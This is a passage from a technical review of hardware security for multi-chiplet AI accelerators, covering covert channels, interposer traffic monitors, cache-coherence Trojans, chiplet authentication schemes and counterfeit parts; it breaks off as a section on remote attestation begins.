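Any of these channels could carry a key, but only the power channels could carry a large model's weights quickly enough to be useful. If a malicious circuit can read the weights, sending them over the package's ordinary links might be simpler, and a covert channel becomes useful when something checks or blocks those links.

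### Countermeasures and their costs

A package designer can place the communication chiplet away from circuits that handle keys. Miketic and colleagues point out that this is one of the few options for someone who buys finished chiplets and can't change their insides. It requires longer wires, which use more energy and add delay. It may also do little to stop leaks through heat. In *High Bandwidth Thermal Covert Channel in 3-D-Integrated Multicore Processors*, Dhananjay, Pavlidis and colleagues (2022) produced the 200-bit channel in the table. Avoiding any overlap between the sender and the receiver slowed the channel by at most 62 per cent, so it would still be fast enough to send a key in a few seconds.

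Knechtel and Sinanoglu rearranged the circuits within each die to even out the heat. On average, this raised power use by 5.38 per cent and the delay of the slowest path, which limits clock speed, by 10.33 per cent. The correlation between power and temperature fell by 7.71 per cent in the lower die but rose slightly in the upper one. This generally seems a poor trade-off, although a designer could choose a layout that protects one sensitive block particularly well.

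A shield would be a grounded metal layer between the chiplets. It would take up space designers want for wiring and would need gaps for the connections between the dies. Miketic and colleagues note that attackers have evaded shields elsewhere by using lower frequencies, and a metal layer a micrometre thick does little to block slowly changing magnetic fields.

Adding capacitors to filter the power supply smooths the victim's current but takes up area. Giechaskiel and colleagues recommend a separate supply for each die, though they expect this to substantially reduce performance and increase energy use. Miketic and colleagues warn that giving each chiplet its own voltage regulator in the interposer could help a different attacker, an owner with a probe, measure the power of one chiplet without the noise of the others.

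Another option is to hide the real activity behind random activity. In *Thermal-aware 3D Design for Side-channel Information Leakage*, Gu, Stow and colleagues (2025) simulated small circuits that produce extra heat whenever a block cools down, a design first presented in 2016. At the strongest setting, the correlation between the instructions and the temperature fell to about zero, and the extra circuits used up to 5.74 per cent of the system's power. Weaker settings sometimes made the leak worse. Knechtel and Sinanoglu object that stacked chips may be unable to tolerate the extra heat.

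Masking, the usual protection against power analysis, is probably the best defence for keys. The circuit combines secret values with fresh random bits before processing them, so that no single intermediate value reveals the key. Masking can make an encryption circuit several times larger, but such circuits take up very little of an accelerator. It also works regardless of where the attacker's sensor is. It would not stop a covert channel, because the sender already has the secret. Miketic and colleagues describe a neural network that detected covert heat channels with 99 per cent accuracy and slowed the processor by less than 0.2 per cent. Such a detector would not catch a chiplet that only measures its neighbour, because there would be no transmission to detect.

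### Keys and weights in an AI accelerator

None of these studies attacked the chiplets of an AI accelerator, so any judgement of the danger to them is an inference. AMD's list of the dies in the MI455X includes no radio chiplet. Di Natale and colleagues cite research on wireless links inside multi-chip AI accelerators, but for now the antenna attack has few targets among AI accelerators.

A voltage sensor in the base die of an HBM stack seems a more realistic threat, especially once custom base dies contain more logic. Such a sensor needs no unusual parts. *RDS* (Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović, 2023) describes one built mainly from an FPGA's ordinary wiring. On one test board, it needed 35 per cent fewer measurement traces on average than the standard design. Memory normally runs on different supply voltages from the processor, which should weaken the signal but might not remove it.

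If the accelerator encrypts its memory, a malicious base die would already hold the encrypted weights and need only the key. Power analysis can use encrypted outputs instead of known inputs, as it did in the cloud experiment, so the die might have both the power measurements and the encrypted data it needs. The attack would still be difficult, because an accelerator would probably run many encryption circuits at once and their signals would overlap.

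Measuring the weights directly looks impractical. At one byte per weight, 432 gigabytes hold 432 billion weights, and recovering one every millisecond would take nearly 14 years. Thousands of multipliers also work at once. Users' inputs to a model may be more exposed, because there is much less data to recover. Spielmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used a voltage sensor to recover the inputs to a neural network on one of Amazon's cloud FPGAs.

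## An interposer that checks the traffic between chiplets

A malicious chiplet may be able to read its neighbours' data over the package's ordinary links, without picking up stray signals. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues proposed checking the traffic on those links in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) and published a detailed design in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020). They assume that any chiplet may contain a Trojan or run malicious software. The chiplets can reach each other and the shared memory only through an active interposer, which contains the communication network and the circuits that check its traffic.

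The interposer doesn't need fast transistors, so a trusted factory could make it with an older process while the buyer gets advanced chiplets on the open market. Nabeel and colleagues were thinking of government agencies, which want small numbers of powerful systems but can't have every part made in a trusted factory. The group has since extended the design and reviewed the work in the similarly titled *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, June 2026).

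The checks would make it much harder for one chiplet to interfere with another's data, but the group has tested them only in simulations and computer layouts. The checks would also do little against malicious memory, and memory is the part of an AI accelerator most likely to contain another company's design.

### Following one memory request

The 2020 design has four chiplets containing a total of 64 small ARM processor cores, and four memory chiplets. A circuit called a transaction monitor sits in front of each memory. In one simulation, core 2 tries to overwrite a number that core 1 has stored.

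The request enters the interposer through a port that belongs to core 2, and the port labels it with that core's identity. Because the port is in the interposer, the chiplet can't change the label and pose as core 1. The port also delivers only traffic meant for core 2, so the core can't listen to other messages.

The monitor then compares the request with a list of rules. Each rule allows one core to read from a range of addresses, write to it, or both. Core 2 may write to the addresses on either side of core 1's number, but no rule lets it write to the number itself. The monitor blocks anything that no rule allows, so the write never reaches the memory. Core 2 receives an error message, and an alert goes to the trusted core inside the interposer that sets the rules and assigns work. The error is the same whether an address is protected or unused, and a refusal takes as long as an approval,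 so a malicious core learns little by trying addresses at random.

The monitor can also block particular data. In another simulation, it stopped a core from writing a secret key into shared memory. This check is much weaker, because it compares the data with a stored value. A malicious core could flip every bit of the key before writing it, and the monitor would let it through.

### Abusing cache coherence

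The ARM cores in that design are very simple. Faster processors keep copies of data in caches, and when one core changes a value, copies in other caches become outdated. Cache coherence refers to the hardware rules that keep these copies consistent. Before a core changes data, it requests exclusive ownership from a directory. The directory signals the other caches to discard their copies, waits for their confirmations and grants the request. The core later sends the changed data back to memory.

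These rules track which core has the latest copy of the data but don't check whether a core is allowed to use it. Each core normally enforces the operating system's permissions before it sends a request, which is reasonable if one company designs all the cores. But a Trojan in a chiplet's cache controller can send requests that its core never made, and the directory will treat them as genuine.

Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2022) simulated such an attack in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems*. The Trojan requested ownership of data that belonged to a program on another chiplet, then sent a false version back to memory. The program had filled a list with zeros and ones, and when it read the list again, the first entry was 5. Every message was legal under the coherence rules, so the software received no indication of an error. Unlike earlier Trojans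 that altered passing messages, this one didn't have to sit between its victim and the memory.

Legal messages can leak data too. The simulated system used MOESI Hammer, the coherence rules from AMD's Opteron server processors, which broadcast many ownership requests to every core. An earlier paper, *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021), used these broadcasts to send a hidden message. A spy program on one chiplet wrote to one group of addresses to send a 1 and another group to send a 0. A Trojan on a different chiplet read the message from the broadcasts, without access to the spy's memory. The channel carried just over 4 million bits per second, about the same rate as the best power channel between dies, and used 0.013 per cent of the network's capacity. Even without a spy program, the Trojan could see which addresses its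 neighbours were writing to.

Many other systems send requests only to caches that the directory lists as having a copy. In those systems, the Trojan would first have to get itself listed by sending a read request for the data.

A transaction monitor would not stop the spy, because the spy writes only to its own memory and the Trojan only observes traffic. Chacon and colleagues therefore designed separate coherence checkers, one at each point where a chiplet joins the interposer. Each checker confirms that the sender's identity belongs to that chiplet and that the type of message makes sense. It then looks up the address in a table that divides memory into 64 regions and records whether each chiplet has read-only, read-write or no access to each region. A forged request for another chiplet's data fails this check, and the whole system stops.

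More checkers sit next to the memory controllers and filter broadcasts. If a chiplet isn't allowed to access a region, it can't have a legitimate copy of the data there, so it doesn't need to receive the request. The checker withholds the request from that chiplet and reports to the requester that the chiplet has no copy. When the researchers repeated the spy's transmission with the checkers on, the Trojan received none of it.

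Stopping the system protects the data but gives a malicious chiplet an easy way to crash the machine. Chacon and colleagues considered isolating only the offending chiplet, but keeping the other cores from waiting forever for its replies would require major changes to the coherence rules. The regions are also large. Each covered 64 megabytes in the simulation, and dividing the MI455X's 432 gigabytes into 64 regions would make each one 6.75 gigabytes. The checkers also depend on a secure operating system to fill in the table correctly, and the researchers left its design to others.

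### What the checks cost

The cost figures come from three studies with different baselines.

| Simulated system | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 64 small ARM cores with transaction monitors | Same active interposer without monitors | 12.95% more power; slowest path 1.13% longer |
| 64 RISC-V cores with transaction monitors | Passive interposer without monitors | Interposer 18.5% smaller, using 3.2% less power |
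| 64 RISC-V cores with transaction monitors | Same active interposer without monitors | 1.17% more power for the whole system |
| 64 RISC-V cores with coherence checkers | Same system with checkers off | About 4% slower on average, 27% at worst |

The first row is from Nabeel and colleagues' 2020 paper. The monitors' overhead looks large because the cores in that system are so small. The overhead also depends on the number of rules. Each monitor held 16 rules for addresses and 16 for data, and each time the researchers doubled those numbers, most of the overhead figures roughly doubled.

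The next two rows are from *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The passive design needed separate chiplets for its network and voltage regulators. Moving both into the interposer left fewer chiplets to fit on top, so the interposer could be smaller. It also let the designers break long wires into short ones, which use less power.

The savings of 18.5 and 3.2 per cent apply only to the interposer, although Williams and colleagues present them as figures for the whole system. Total silicon, including the working chiplets, falls by about 15 per cent, based on the dimensions in Park and colleagues' paper. The whole system's current falls by less than 1 per cent. The savings come from using an active interposer, not from the security features. Without the monitors, the interposer would have used 66.7 milliwatts instead of 167.2, so the monitors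 consumed most of the power saved by the active design.

The slowdown in the last row comes from Chacon and colleagues' 2021 simulation, in which the chiplets ran at 1 gigahertz and the interposer at 250 megahertz. The average covers a selection of standard test programs. The worst result was for sphinx3, a speech recognition program whose data was often missing from the cache, so that requests for it had to pass through the checkers. Adding buffers to the network reduced the average slowdown to about 2 per cent. When two programs ran on separate chiplets, the results ranged from 5 per cent slower to 6 per cent faster. The speedups occurred because removing unnecessary broadcasts freed space on the network. The journal version, *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems*, reports that the slowdown shrinks as the system and its memory grow.

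Sphinx3 may be a better guide to AI workloads than the average. A language model rereads most of its weights from memory as it generates text, because they are far too large to fit in a cache. But accelerators keep many memory requests in progress at once, so a short delay to each matters less than a limit on total bandwidth.

### Hiding the connections from chiplet makers

A trusted interposer can also hide how the chiplets are connected. In split manufacturing, several factories make different parts of a design so that no untrusted factory sees all of it. In the original version, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. With chiplets, the foundries make the dies, and the trusted factory makes the interposer that connects them. A foundry that doesn't know what a die connects to will find it harder to copy the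 product or decide where a Trojan would do the most damage.

An attacker can often guess the hidden connections because design software places connected circuits close together. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018) also point out that a foundry can buy the previous version of a product and compare it with the new layout to see what has changed. They propose adding dummy connections that look real to anyone who takes the chip apart.

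Putting some of the logic in the trusted part hides more of the design, but logic takes up much more space when it is made with an older process. When Patnaik and colleagues split circuits between a trusted 180-nanometre die and an untrusted 45-nanometre die of the same size, they could move only about 8 per cent of the logic to the trusted die. Large interposers with many transistors are also more likely to have defects. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that, at a high defect rate, 94.1 per cent of passive interposers would work, compared with 92.4 per cent if circuits covered a tenth of the area and 61.5 per cent if they covered all of it. Adding monitors should reduce the share of working interposers only slightly, since the circuits in Park and colleagues' interposer, including the network, fill less than 3 per cent of the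 space available for them.

Split manufacturing offers little protection against a malicious chiplet supplier, who designed the die and knows what it does. Standard connections between chiplets would make guessing even easier, because the standard defines each contact's purpose. The Trojan that forges coherence messages can find its target by monitoring traffic, without knowing the interposer's layout.

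### A security chiplet instead

According to Williams and colleagues, most proposals for a root of trust in a multi-chiplet package put it on a separate die. This security chiplet would hold keys, check the other chiplets' identities and help them set up protected links. The proposals they cite include articles from Rambus and PUFsecurity, two companies that sell security circuits.

A security chiplet works with passive interposers, which most packages already use. One company could design it, have it certified and sell it for many products. It can also do jobs that the monitors don't, such as checking software before it starts. Because most data doesn't pass through it, it doesn't have to slow the system down.

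The interposer's designers argue that a security chiplet can check only the messages that reach it, so a malicious chiplet could bypass it. Sending all traffic through the security chiplet would prevent this but create a bottleneck. Security chiplets also tend to need the other dies to cooperate, and a malicious chiplet can't be relied on to do so. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Security Risks Underestimated*, Guillaume Boillet of the chip design company Arteris says that some countermeasures need the chiplets and the software to work together. The interposer works with unmodified chiplets.

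Williams and colleagues also warn that an untrusted foundry could compromise the security chiplet. This objection is weaker, because a trusted factory could make a small security die at least as easily as a large interposer. Nabeel and colleagues reply that the buyer would then need two trusted parts, since someone could also tamper with the interposer.

The interposer's main advantage is that the chiplets can communicate only through it. A package could combine it with a security chiplet, which would manage keys and identities while the interposer enforced the rules. Williams and colleagues list secure start-up as a possible addition to their design.

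### Who still has to be trusted

Nabeel and colleagues state that trusted parties must design and make the interposer and assemble the package. Whoever makes the interposer could leave out a check or add a hidden way around it, and would then have access to all the traffic. A dishonest assembler could substitute a different interposer. The checks also don't stop anyone from weakening the interposer's power wires.

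An interposer made with an older process is easier to inspect. When Puschner and colleagues compared chips with their design files, they found every planted change at 65 nanometres, the process that Park and colleagues chose for their interposer. At the speed of that experiment, one microscope would need about seven weeks to image an interposer of that size. But imaging would destroy the sample, so it couldn't show that the assembler used a genuine interposer in every package.

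With CoWoS, TSMC often does both manufacturing and assembly, so a buyer who worries about TSMC would have to find another company to assemble the package. A buyer who trusts TSMC could also benefit from the checks if some of the chiplet designs came from elsewhere, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is still rare.

The review doesn't cover true vertical stacks. Dies bonded face to face exchange data directly, so an interposer underneath can't check what passes between them and would have to treat the whole stack as one chiplet. Park and colleagues' design has a similar gap even without stacking, because the direct link between each processor chiplet and its own cache chiplet bypasses the monitors.

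A malicious chiplet can also obey every rule and still compute wrong answers, because the monitors check where a result goes but not whether it is correct. Nabeel and colleagues suggest repeating important calculations on several chiplets and taking the majority answer. For a large AI model, this would require about three times as much computing, and the chiplets would have to come from different sources so that they didn't share a Trojan.

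### Fitting the checks into an AI accelerator

Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, argue that accelerators for language models need this kind of protection. The models move large amounts of data in predictable patterns, which a malicious chiplet might use to work out a model's structure or steal its weights. The researchers say the security of accelerators with chiplets from several suppliers remains unaddressed, but they don't test their own design on such an accelerator.

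Speed would be a serious obstacle. In the coherence simulation, four 64-bit links at 250 megahertz connected the interposer to the memory controllers, with a combined capacity of 8 gigabytes per second in each direction. The HBM4 memory standard allows 8 gigabits per second on each data wire. At that rate, the MI455X's 24,576 wires would carry about 25 terabytes per second, roughly 3,000 times as much as the simulated links. If each message held 64 bytes, the interposer would need about 1,500 checkers, each approving one message per clock cycle. Larger messages or a faster interposer would reduce the number, but the group has not shown a design near this scale.

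The checkers might also lack the information they need. In most accelerators, the memory controller is on the processor, and the commands that cross the interposer don't show which core requested the data. A checker there could limit a whole die to part of the memory but couldn't set separate limits for each core on that die.

It is also unclear how the checks would work with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard that many large chip companies support for links between chiplets. Williams and colleagues leave this to future work. A UCIe link normally runs straight from one die to another. To check its traffic, the interposer would have to receive each message, read it and send it on over a second link, which would add delay and use power. UCIe can carry existing protocols such as PCI Express and CXL, both of which have optional encryption. If the encryption covered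 the addresses, the interposer couldn't read them without the keys. The checkers next to the memory controllers also change some messages, and a chiplet that verified its messages would reject the changed ones as tampered with.

Even a fast, compatible checker would leave the memory largely unguarded. The rules restrict what the processor chiplets may request, but a malicious memory stack can read or change anything stored in it. Nabeel and colleagues suggest keeping error-correcting codes in a separate, trusted memory, though they did not build this. Such codes contain no secret, although Williams and colleagues describe them as cryptographic. With the suggested four check bits per byte, 16 different bytes share each code, so a malicious memory could replace one byte with another that passes the check. The processor could protect its data better by encrypting it and adding a keyed check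 value before sending it to memory, which doesn't require an active interposer.

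## Authenticating chiplets to keep counterfeits out

Checking the traffic between chiplets limits what a bad part can do, but it doesn't show whether the parts in the package are the ones the designer ordered. In *SAFE-SiP*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) propose that each chiplet prove its identity after assembly without revealing the secret it uses as proof. They estimate that the check takes microseconds and needs very little silicon. But passing it shows only that a chiplet matches the one its supplier registered, so a chiplet that had a Trojan inside when it was registered will also pass.

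### Five kinds of counterfeit

A recycled part is a used one sold as new. It is more likely to be a whole accelerator than a single chiplet, because bare dies are hard to remove intact. A remarked part carries a false label, usually for a faster or more reliable grade. A bare die may have no readable label, so a dishonest broker might only have to change the tray it comes in or a line in a data file.

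An overproduced part is one the foundry made from the right masks but without the customer's permission. It could reach an assembler through a broker during a shortage. It may be physically identical to a genuine part, so that nobody could tell them apart under a microscope. A cloned part copies another company's design, and standard connections between chiplets would make it easier to fit a clone into someone else's package. An out-of-specification part failed a test, but somebody sold it instead of scrapping it. If the fault appears only at high temperature, the part might pass a quick test after assembly.

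### Fraud, smuggling and sabotage

Most public cases involving GPUs are frauds against buyers of second-hand graphics cards. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) describes a Chinese dealer who paid 1,500 yuan, about $221, for an RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card that people also use for AI. The processor was plastic, the memory was also fake, and one marking suggested that the processor dated from 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a more careful fake, which a customer in Russia bought as a bare board to repair. Neither card could compute anything, so these frauds work only on buyers who can't switch the card on first.

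Substitutes that work are more relevant to chiplets. TechSpot also describes a repair technician in China who found dies from the older RTX 3090 or 3080 in three of the four RTX 4090 cards he had received. Such a card would run, but more slowly than a real RTX 4090.

The largest known deception with AI hardware was an attempt to evade export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people over servers allegedly diverted to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers to hide the absence of the real ones (Fortune, 2026). Cameras allegedly filmed one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers to the replicas' boxes. The replicas allegedly passed an inspection and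 were later used to mislead auditors from the U.S. Department of Commerce. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

None of these cases involved sabotage, and there seems to be no public case of a counterfeit chiplet inside a finished AI accelerator. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few owners would take apart a working accelerator.

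### How SAFE-SiP checks a package

SAFE-SiP draws on multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose two companies each hold a secret number and want to know only whether the numbers are equal. One company writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random string, called a label. The other company gets the labels for its own number through an exchange that hides the number from the first. It then evaluates this "garbled" circuit and gets a label that means yes or no. It can't tell which of the other labels stand for 0 or 1, so it learns nothing else.

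The parties in SAFE-SiP are the chiplet suppliers and the integrator, the company that designs the package. At enrolment, each supplier provides a signature for its chiplet as a reference for later checks. The chiplet contains one circuit that produces the signature, another that garbles it, and a third that computes a SHA-256 hash. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from that output.

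The integrator sends the chiplets and interposer to a packaging company, which SAFE-SiP treats as untrusted. When the package returns and starts for the first time, a chiplet that the integrator trusts requests the others' signatures through the standard interface for testing dies inside a package. Each chiplet replaces every bit of its signature with a random bit and a random label, which can turn 64 bits into 4,096. It then hashes the result and sends only the hash.

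The trusted chiplet compares the other chiplet's response with the supplier's reference. If they match, it stores the hash in write-once memory. At every later startup, it requests another response, compares the new hash with the stored one and disables any chiplet whose hash doesn't match.

### Gaps in the security argument

To pass the check, a counterfeiter must produce the right signature. Tashdid and colleagues calculate that finding it by brute force would take at least 2¹⁹² attempts, multiplying 2⁶⁴ for the random bits by 2¹²⁸ for the hash. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the attacker has to overcome both obstacles, and an attacker who already knows the signature might not have to overcome either. The foundry is an obvious candidate because it makes the circuit that produces the signature. If the signature is fixed in the layout, the foundry could work it out from its own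 files.

The random bits also seem hard to reconcile with the stored hash. If a chiplet draws new random bits at every start, its hash won't match the stored one. If it reuses the old bits, the hash will match, but someone who recorded it once could replay it. Hashing also destroys the labels a party needs to evaluate a garbled circuit, so the last step looks more like an ordinary comparison of two hashes than multi-party computation. The published description doesn't resolve these problems.

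The team also simulated faults by flipping bits, which changed up to 49.41 per cent of the output. Any altered input changes SHA-256's output by about this much, so the test confirms that the hash function works but provides little evidence about the rest of the scheme.

The scheme depends entirely on the trusted chiplet, so a packaging company could defeat it by substituting a chiplet that approves every part. The team made much the same criticism of its own work later that year in *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025). In that design, several of the integrator's chiplets check each other and then jointly check the rest. If a chiplet fails a check, others test it again by a different route to see whether the chiplet or the connection is at fault. The design helps if an attacker has compromised one of the integrator's chiplets, but much less if the same dishonest foundry made all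 of them.

AuthenTree also drops garbling, because the team had concluded that hashing was sufficient. A few months later, *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) brought garbling back, describing a complete two-party computation between each chiplet and the interposer. The interposer sends the chiplet a garbled circuit of 0.6 to 1 megabytes and obtains only the result of the identity check and a token for that session.

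An ordinary digital signature might be simpler. The chiplet would sign a fresh random number with its private key, and anyone could check the result with the matching public key. The integrator would never need the chiplet's secret, which is the main goal of SAFE-SiP. Tashdid and colleagues object that PQC-HI, a scheme that uses cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, takes 1 to 10 milliseconds and relies on one trusted part. The reliance on one trusted part is a serious concern, but the delay hardly matters for an accelerator that starts once and then runs for weeks.

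### What the checks cost

The team estimated how much area and power SAFE-SiP needs by running it through chip design software with five open-source designs in 14-nanometre technology. The circuits increased the area by an average of 3.05 per cent and the power by between 2 and 34 per cent, though the 34 per cent increase was for a small processor that uses only 13 milliwatts. SAFE-SiP needs about 0.1 square millimetres and 4 milliwatts per chiplet, which is negligible in an accelerator that draws a kilowatt.

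The table compares it with later and rival schemes. Most of the figures come from the team's own comparisons.

| Scheme | Who decides whether a chiplet is genuine | Extra area (mm²) | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-SiP | One trusted chiplet | 0.1 per chiplet | 1–2 microseconds |
| AuthenTree | Several of the integrator's chiplets | 0.007 per chiplet | Under 1 microsecond |
| InterPUF | The interposer | 0.008 for one chiplet | 5–30 microseconds |
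| PQC-HI | A central trusted part | Not reported | 1–10 milliseconds |
| SECT-HI, which also encrypts test data | A central trusted part | 5.11 | 280 milliseconds |

InterPUF's area figure seems too low. It equals the area of the interposer's identity circuit plus one hash circuit, so it apparently leaves out the hardware for the two-party computation. The percentages in the SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree papers are not comparable, because the same processors are about 3.7 times smaller in the AuthenTree paper. With those smaller sizes, SAFE-SiP would add about 29 per cent to the smallest processor's area, compared with the 8 per cent the team originally reported.

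The choice for AI accelerators should depend much more on who holds the secrets and which component makes the final authentication decision than on any of these differences. Even SECT-HI would take up less than 1 per cent of a large die and delay startup by a fraction of a second.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

SAFE-SiP can work with many kinds of signature, but if every copy of a die has the same one, the foundry's surplus dies will pass too. To catch overproduction, each die needs a unique signature. A physical unclonable function (PUF) provides one by measuring small manufacturing differences that even the manufacturer can't reproduce at will.

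A common type of PUF races two signals along paths of the same nominal length. One path is always slightly faster because of tiny variations in the transistors and wires. The challenge is a string of bits that selects the paths, and the response records which signal arrived first in each race. During enrolment, a tester sends the chip a set of challenges and saves the responses. To check the chip later, a verifier repeats one of the challenges and compares the new response with the saved one.

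Some races are so close that heat or electrical noise can change the winner. Suppose a chip produced the response 10110010 at enrolment and produces 10110110 a year later, a difference of one bit. Another chip might produce 01101011, which differs from the enrolled response in five bits. A verifier who tolerates up to two differences will accept the first chip and reject the second. But 37 of the 256 possible 8-bit responses are within two bits of the enrolled one, so about one in seven chips with random responses would also pass.

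Longer responses solve this problem. In simulations of InterPUF, repeated responses from the same chip differed in about 1.9 per cent of bits, and responses from different chips differed in about 46.5 per cent. For a 256-bit response, that is about 5 bits and 119 bits. A limit of 40 differing bits would leave a wide margin on both sides. Even a pair of chips three standard deviations below the average difference would differ in about 63 bits.

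A verifier can't apply such a limit to a hash, because one wrong bit in the response changes the whole hash. At an error rate of 1.9 per cent, a chip would reproduce all 256 bits correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. InterPUF therefore repeats each race, takes the majority result and keeps only the most stable challenges. Designers can also store correction data that helps the chip recover its original response. These measures have to work for years, as the chip ages and its temperature changes. Tashdid and colleagues simulated only five chips and acknowledge that they still need to test the design in silicon.

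An attacker who can't copy a PUF may be able to predict its responses. With enough recorded challenges and responses, a machine learning model can sometimes work out the delays and answer new challenges. InterPUF hides the raw responses to prevent this. A simple model trained on 8,000 examples predicted new responses no better than chance. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because other researchers have broken related designs with more data and better-suited models.

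InterPUF puts the racing paths in the interposer, which gives the interposer an identity too. The same circuits can compare the delays of many similar routes and flag one that is unexpectedly slow, perhaps because somebody has diverted it. This comparison needs no golden sample, but it would not detect a weakened power wire, which carries no racing signals. The design also requires an interposer with switchable wiring, which is still a research topic.

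Another type of PUF sends the racing signals from one die to another through the bumps and package wiring. Replacing either die would change the response, so the check covers the assembly as well as the parts. Tashdid and colleagues warn that one such scheme is sensitive to its environment.

Both types need power and working circuits, but a nano-mechanical fingerprint can identify a part that has neither, such as a passive interposer or a bare substrate. The fingerprint is a tiny structure that a manufacturer could attach to the part. It vibrates at several frequencies that differ slightly from one copy to the next, and an external reader measures them. But it identifies only the surface it is attached to. If it is on the lid, someone could replace the dies underneath and put the same lid back.

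### A genuine part can still be malicious

All these methods compare a part with a record made at enrolment, so anything wrong with the part at that time is included in the reference. Tashdid and colleagues state that SAFE-SiP verifies where a chiplet comes from but can't establish whether its supplier is trustworthy. It would also miss a Trojan that a foundry added without touching the signature or garbling circuits. AuthenTree and InterPUF don't cover such Trojans either.

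| Problem | Result of an identity check | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled part | Passes | Ageing sensor, or a record of its first sale |
| Remarked part | Passes if only the label is false | Grade recorded with its identity |
| Overproduced part | Fails only if each die has its own identity | Count of dies made, if the foundry reports honestly |
| Cloned part | Fails unless the copyist also has the secret | Comparison with the genuine die |
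| Out-of-specification part | Passes if enrolled before rejection | Test results recorded with its identity |
| Trojan in the supplier's design | Passes | Independent review of the design |

The timing of enrolment therefore matters. InterPUF enrols the interposer after packaging, on the test equipment of an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT). A security module confirms the tester's identity and signs the result. If the OSAT has already swapped the interposer, the module will sign the identity of the wrong one. InterPUF avoids this problem by assuming that enrolment happens in a trusted environment, even though its threat model includes dishonest packaging companies.

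Suppliers could enrol their dies earlier, while they are still on the wafer, so that the check after assembly would reveal a swap at the OSAT. But thinning, stacking and mounting a die put mechanical stress on it, which can change the speed of its transistors. The verifier would have to tolerate more errors or choose challenges whose responses survive packaging. Early enrolment also would not detect a Trojan that was in the mask.

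Authentication can still make other inspections more useful. InterPUF's enrolment record links each identity to a wafer and a production lot. If a laboratory images a few dies from one lot and finds them clean, the buyer has some evidence that the foundry didn't alter the masks used for the rest of the lot. Without trustworthy identities, the buyer can't be sure the other dies came from the same lot.

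### Ageing sensors and custody records

A recycled part has a genuine identity, so the buyer also needs to know its history. An ageing sensor can help by comparing two ring oscillators on the same die, one that runs whenever the chip is on and one that runs only during the measurement. Transistors slow down with use, so the difference in speed between the oscillators grows. Because they share a die, the comparison cancels out most of the variation in speed between dies. The method works best for heavily used parts, such as an accelerator that has spent three years in a data centre. It may miss a part that ran for only a few days, and it doesn't detect new counterfeits.

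A custody record lists who held a part at each step between the foundry and its owner. Each company can sign its entry so that any later change can be detected. If two packages have the same identity, or a package turns up after its owner reported it scrapped, the buyer knows something is wrong. But the record is incomplete when companies don't report, and a company that sells used accelerators as new has little reason to report those sales.

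The dummy servers also show that the records and serial numbers could be correct even if the object in the box was a replica, because a sticker can be moved from one box to another. If the inspectors had switched on the servers and requested a signed response from each accelerator, the replicas could not have produced one. This test would link each record to a physical chip, but it would make the inspection much longer. It still would not show where a genuine chip had been since the previous check.

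### Inspecting parts that cannot identify themselves

Many parts have no PUF, key or ageing sensor, so buyers have to examine them for signs of counterfeiting. AS6171, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International, sets out methods for testing suspect electronic parts, including visual inspection, X-ray imaging, acoustic microscopy, chemical analysis, opening the package and electrical tests. The laboratory runs more of these tests when the risk is higher, for example when a part comes from an unknown broker and will be used in an aircraft.

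The standard complements authentication because inspectors can use it on parts that have no built-in identity. They can find sanded-off markings, signs of earlier soldering or a die of the wrong size, and would have recognised the plastic RTX 4090 quickly. But they can't distinguish an overproduced die from an ordered one if the two are physically the same, and their methods are not designed to find a small Trojan.

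Counterfeits are harder to detect in packages with several dies. Much counterfeit inspection looks for marks on the outside of a package, but a counterfeit chiplet would be under a genuine lid with genuine markings. X-rays can show the number and size of the dies but much less of their detail. Opening the package destroys an expensive accelerator and still leaves the base dies of the memory stacks hidden.

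Comparing a unit with a known good one is also harder. Nvidia buys memory from three companies, so two genuine accelerators of the same model might contain visibly different memory stacks. An inspector who doesn't know which combinations the manufacturer approved could reject a genuine unit or accept a counterfeit one.

Electrical tests also require information from each supplier. The test interface that SAFE-SiP uses can give a laboratory access to individual dies in a finished package, but the laboratory needs to know the expected responses, which suppliers often keep secret. A trustworthy assembler could examine bare dies before mounting them, when they are easier to reach and cost less to destroy in testing.

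## Remote attestation of AI accelerators under physical attack

A company that rents an AI accelerator in someone else's data centre can't open it, X-ray it or check its markings, so it relies on remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. Three studies published in 2025 showed that someone with access to a server can defeat the protection around the server's secrets with equipment costing no more than about $1,000, and in two of them the researchers forged attestation reports. All three attacks tapped the server's ordinary memory and did not require opening an accelerator.

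### From a fused key to a signed report

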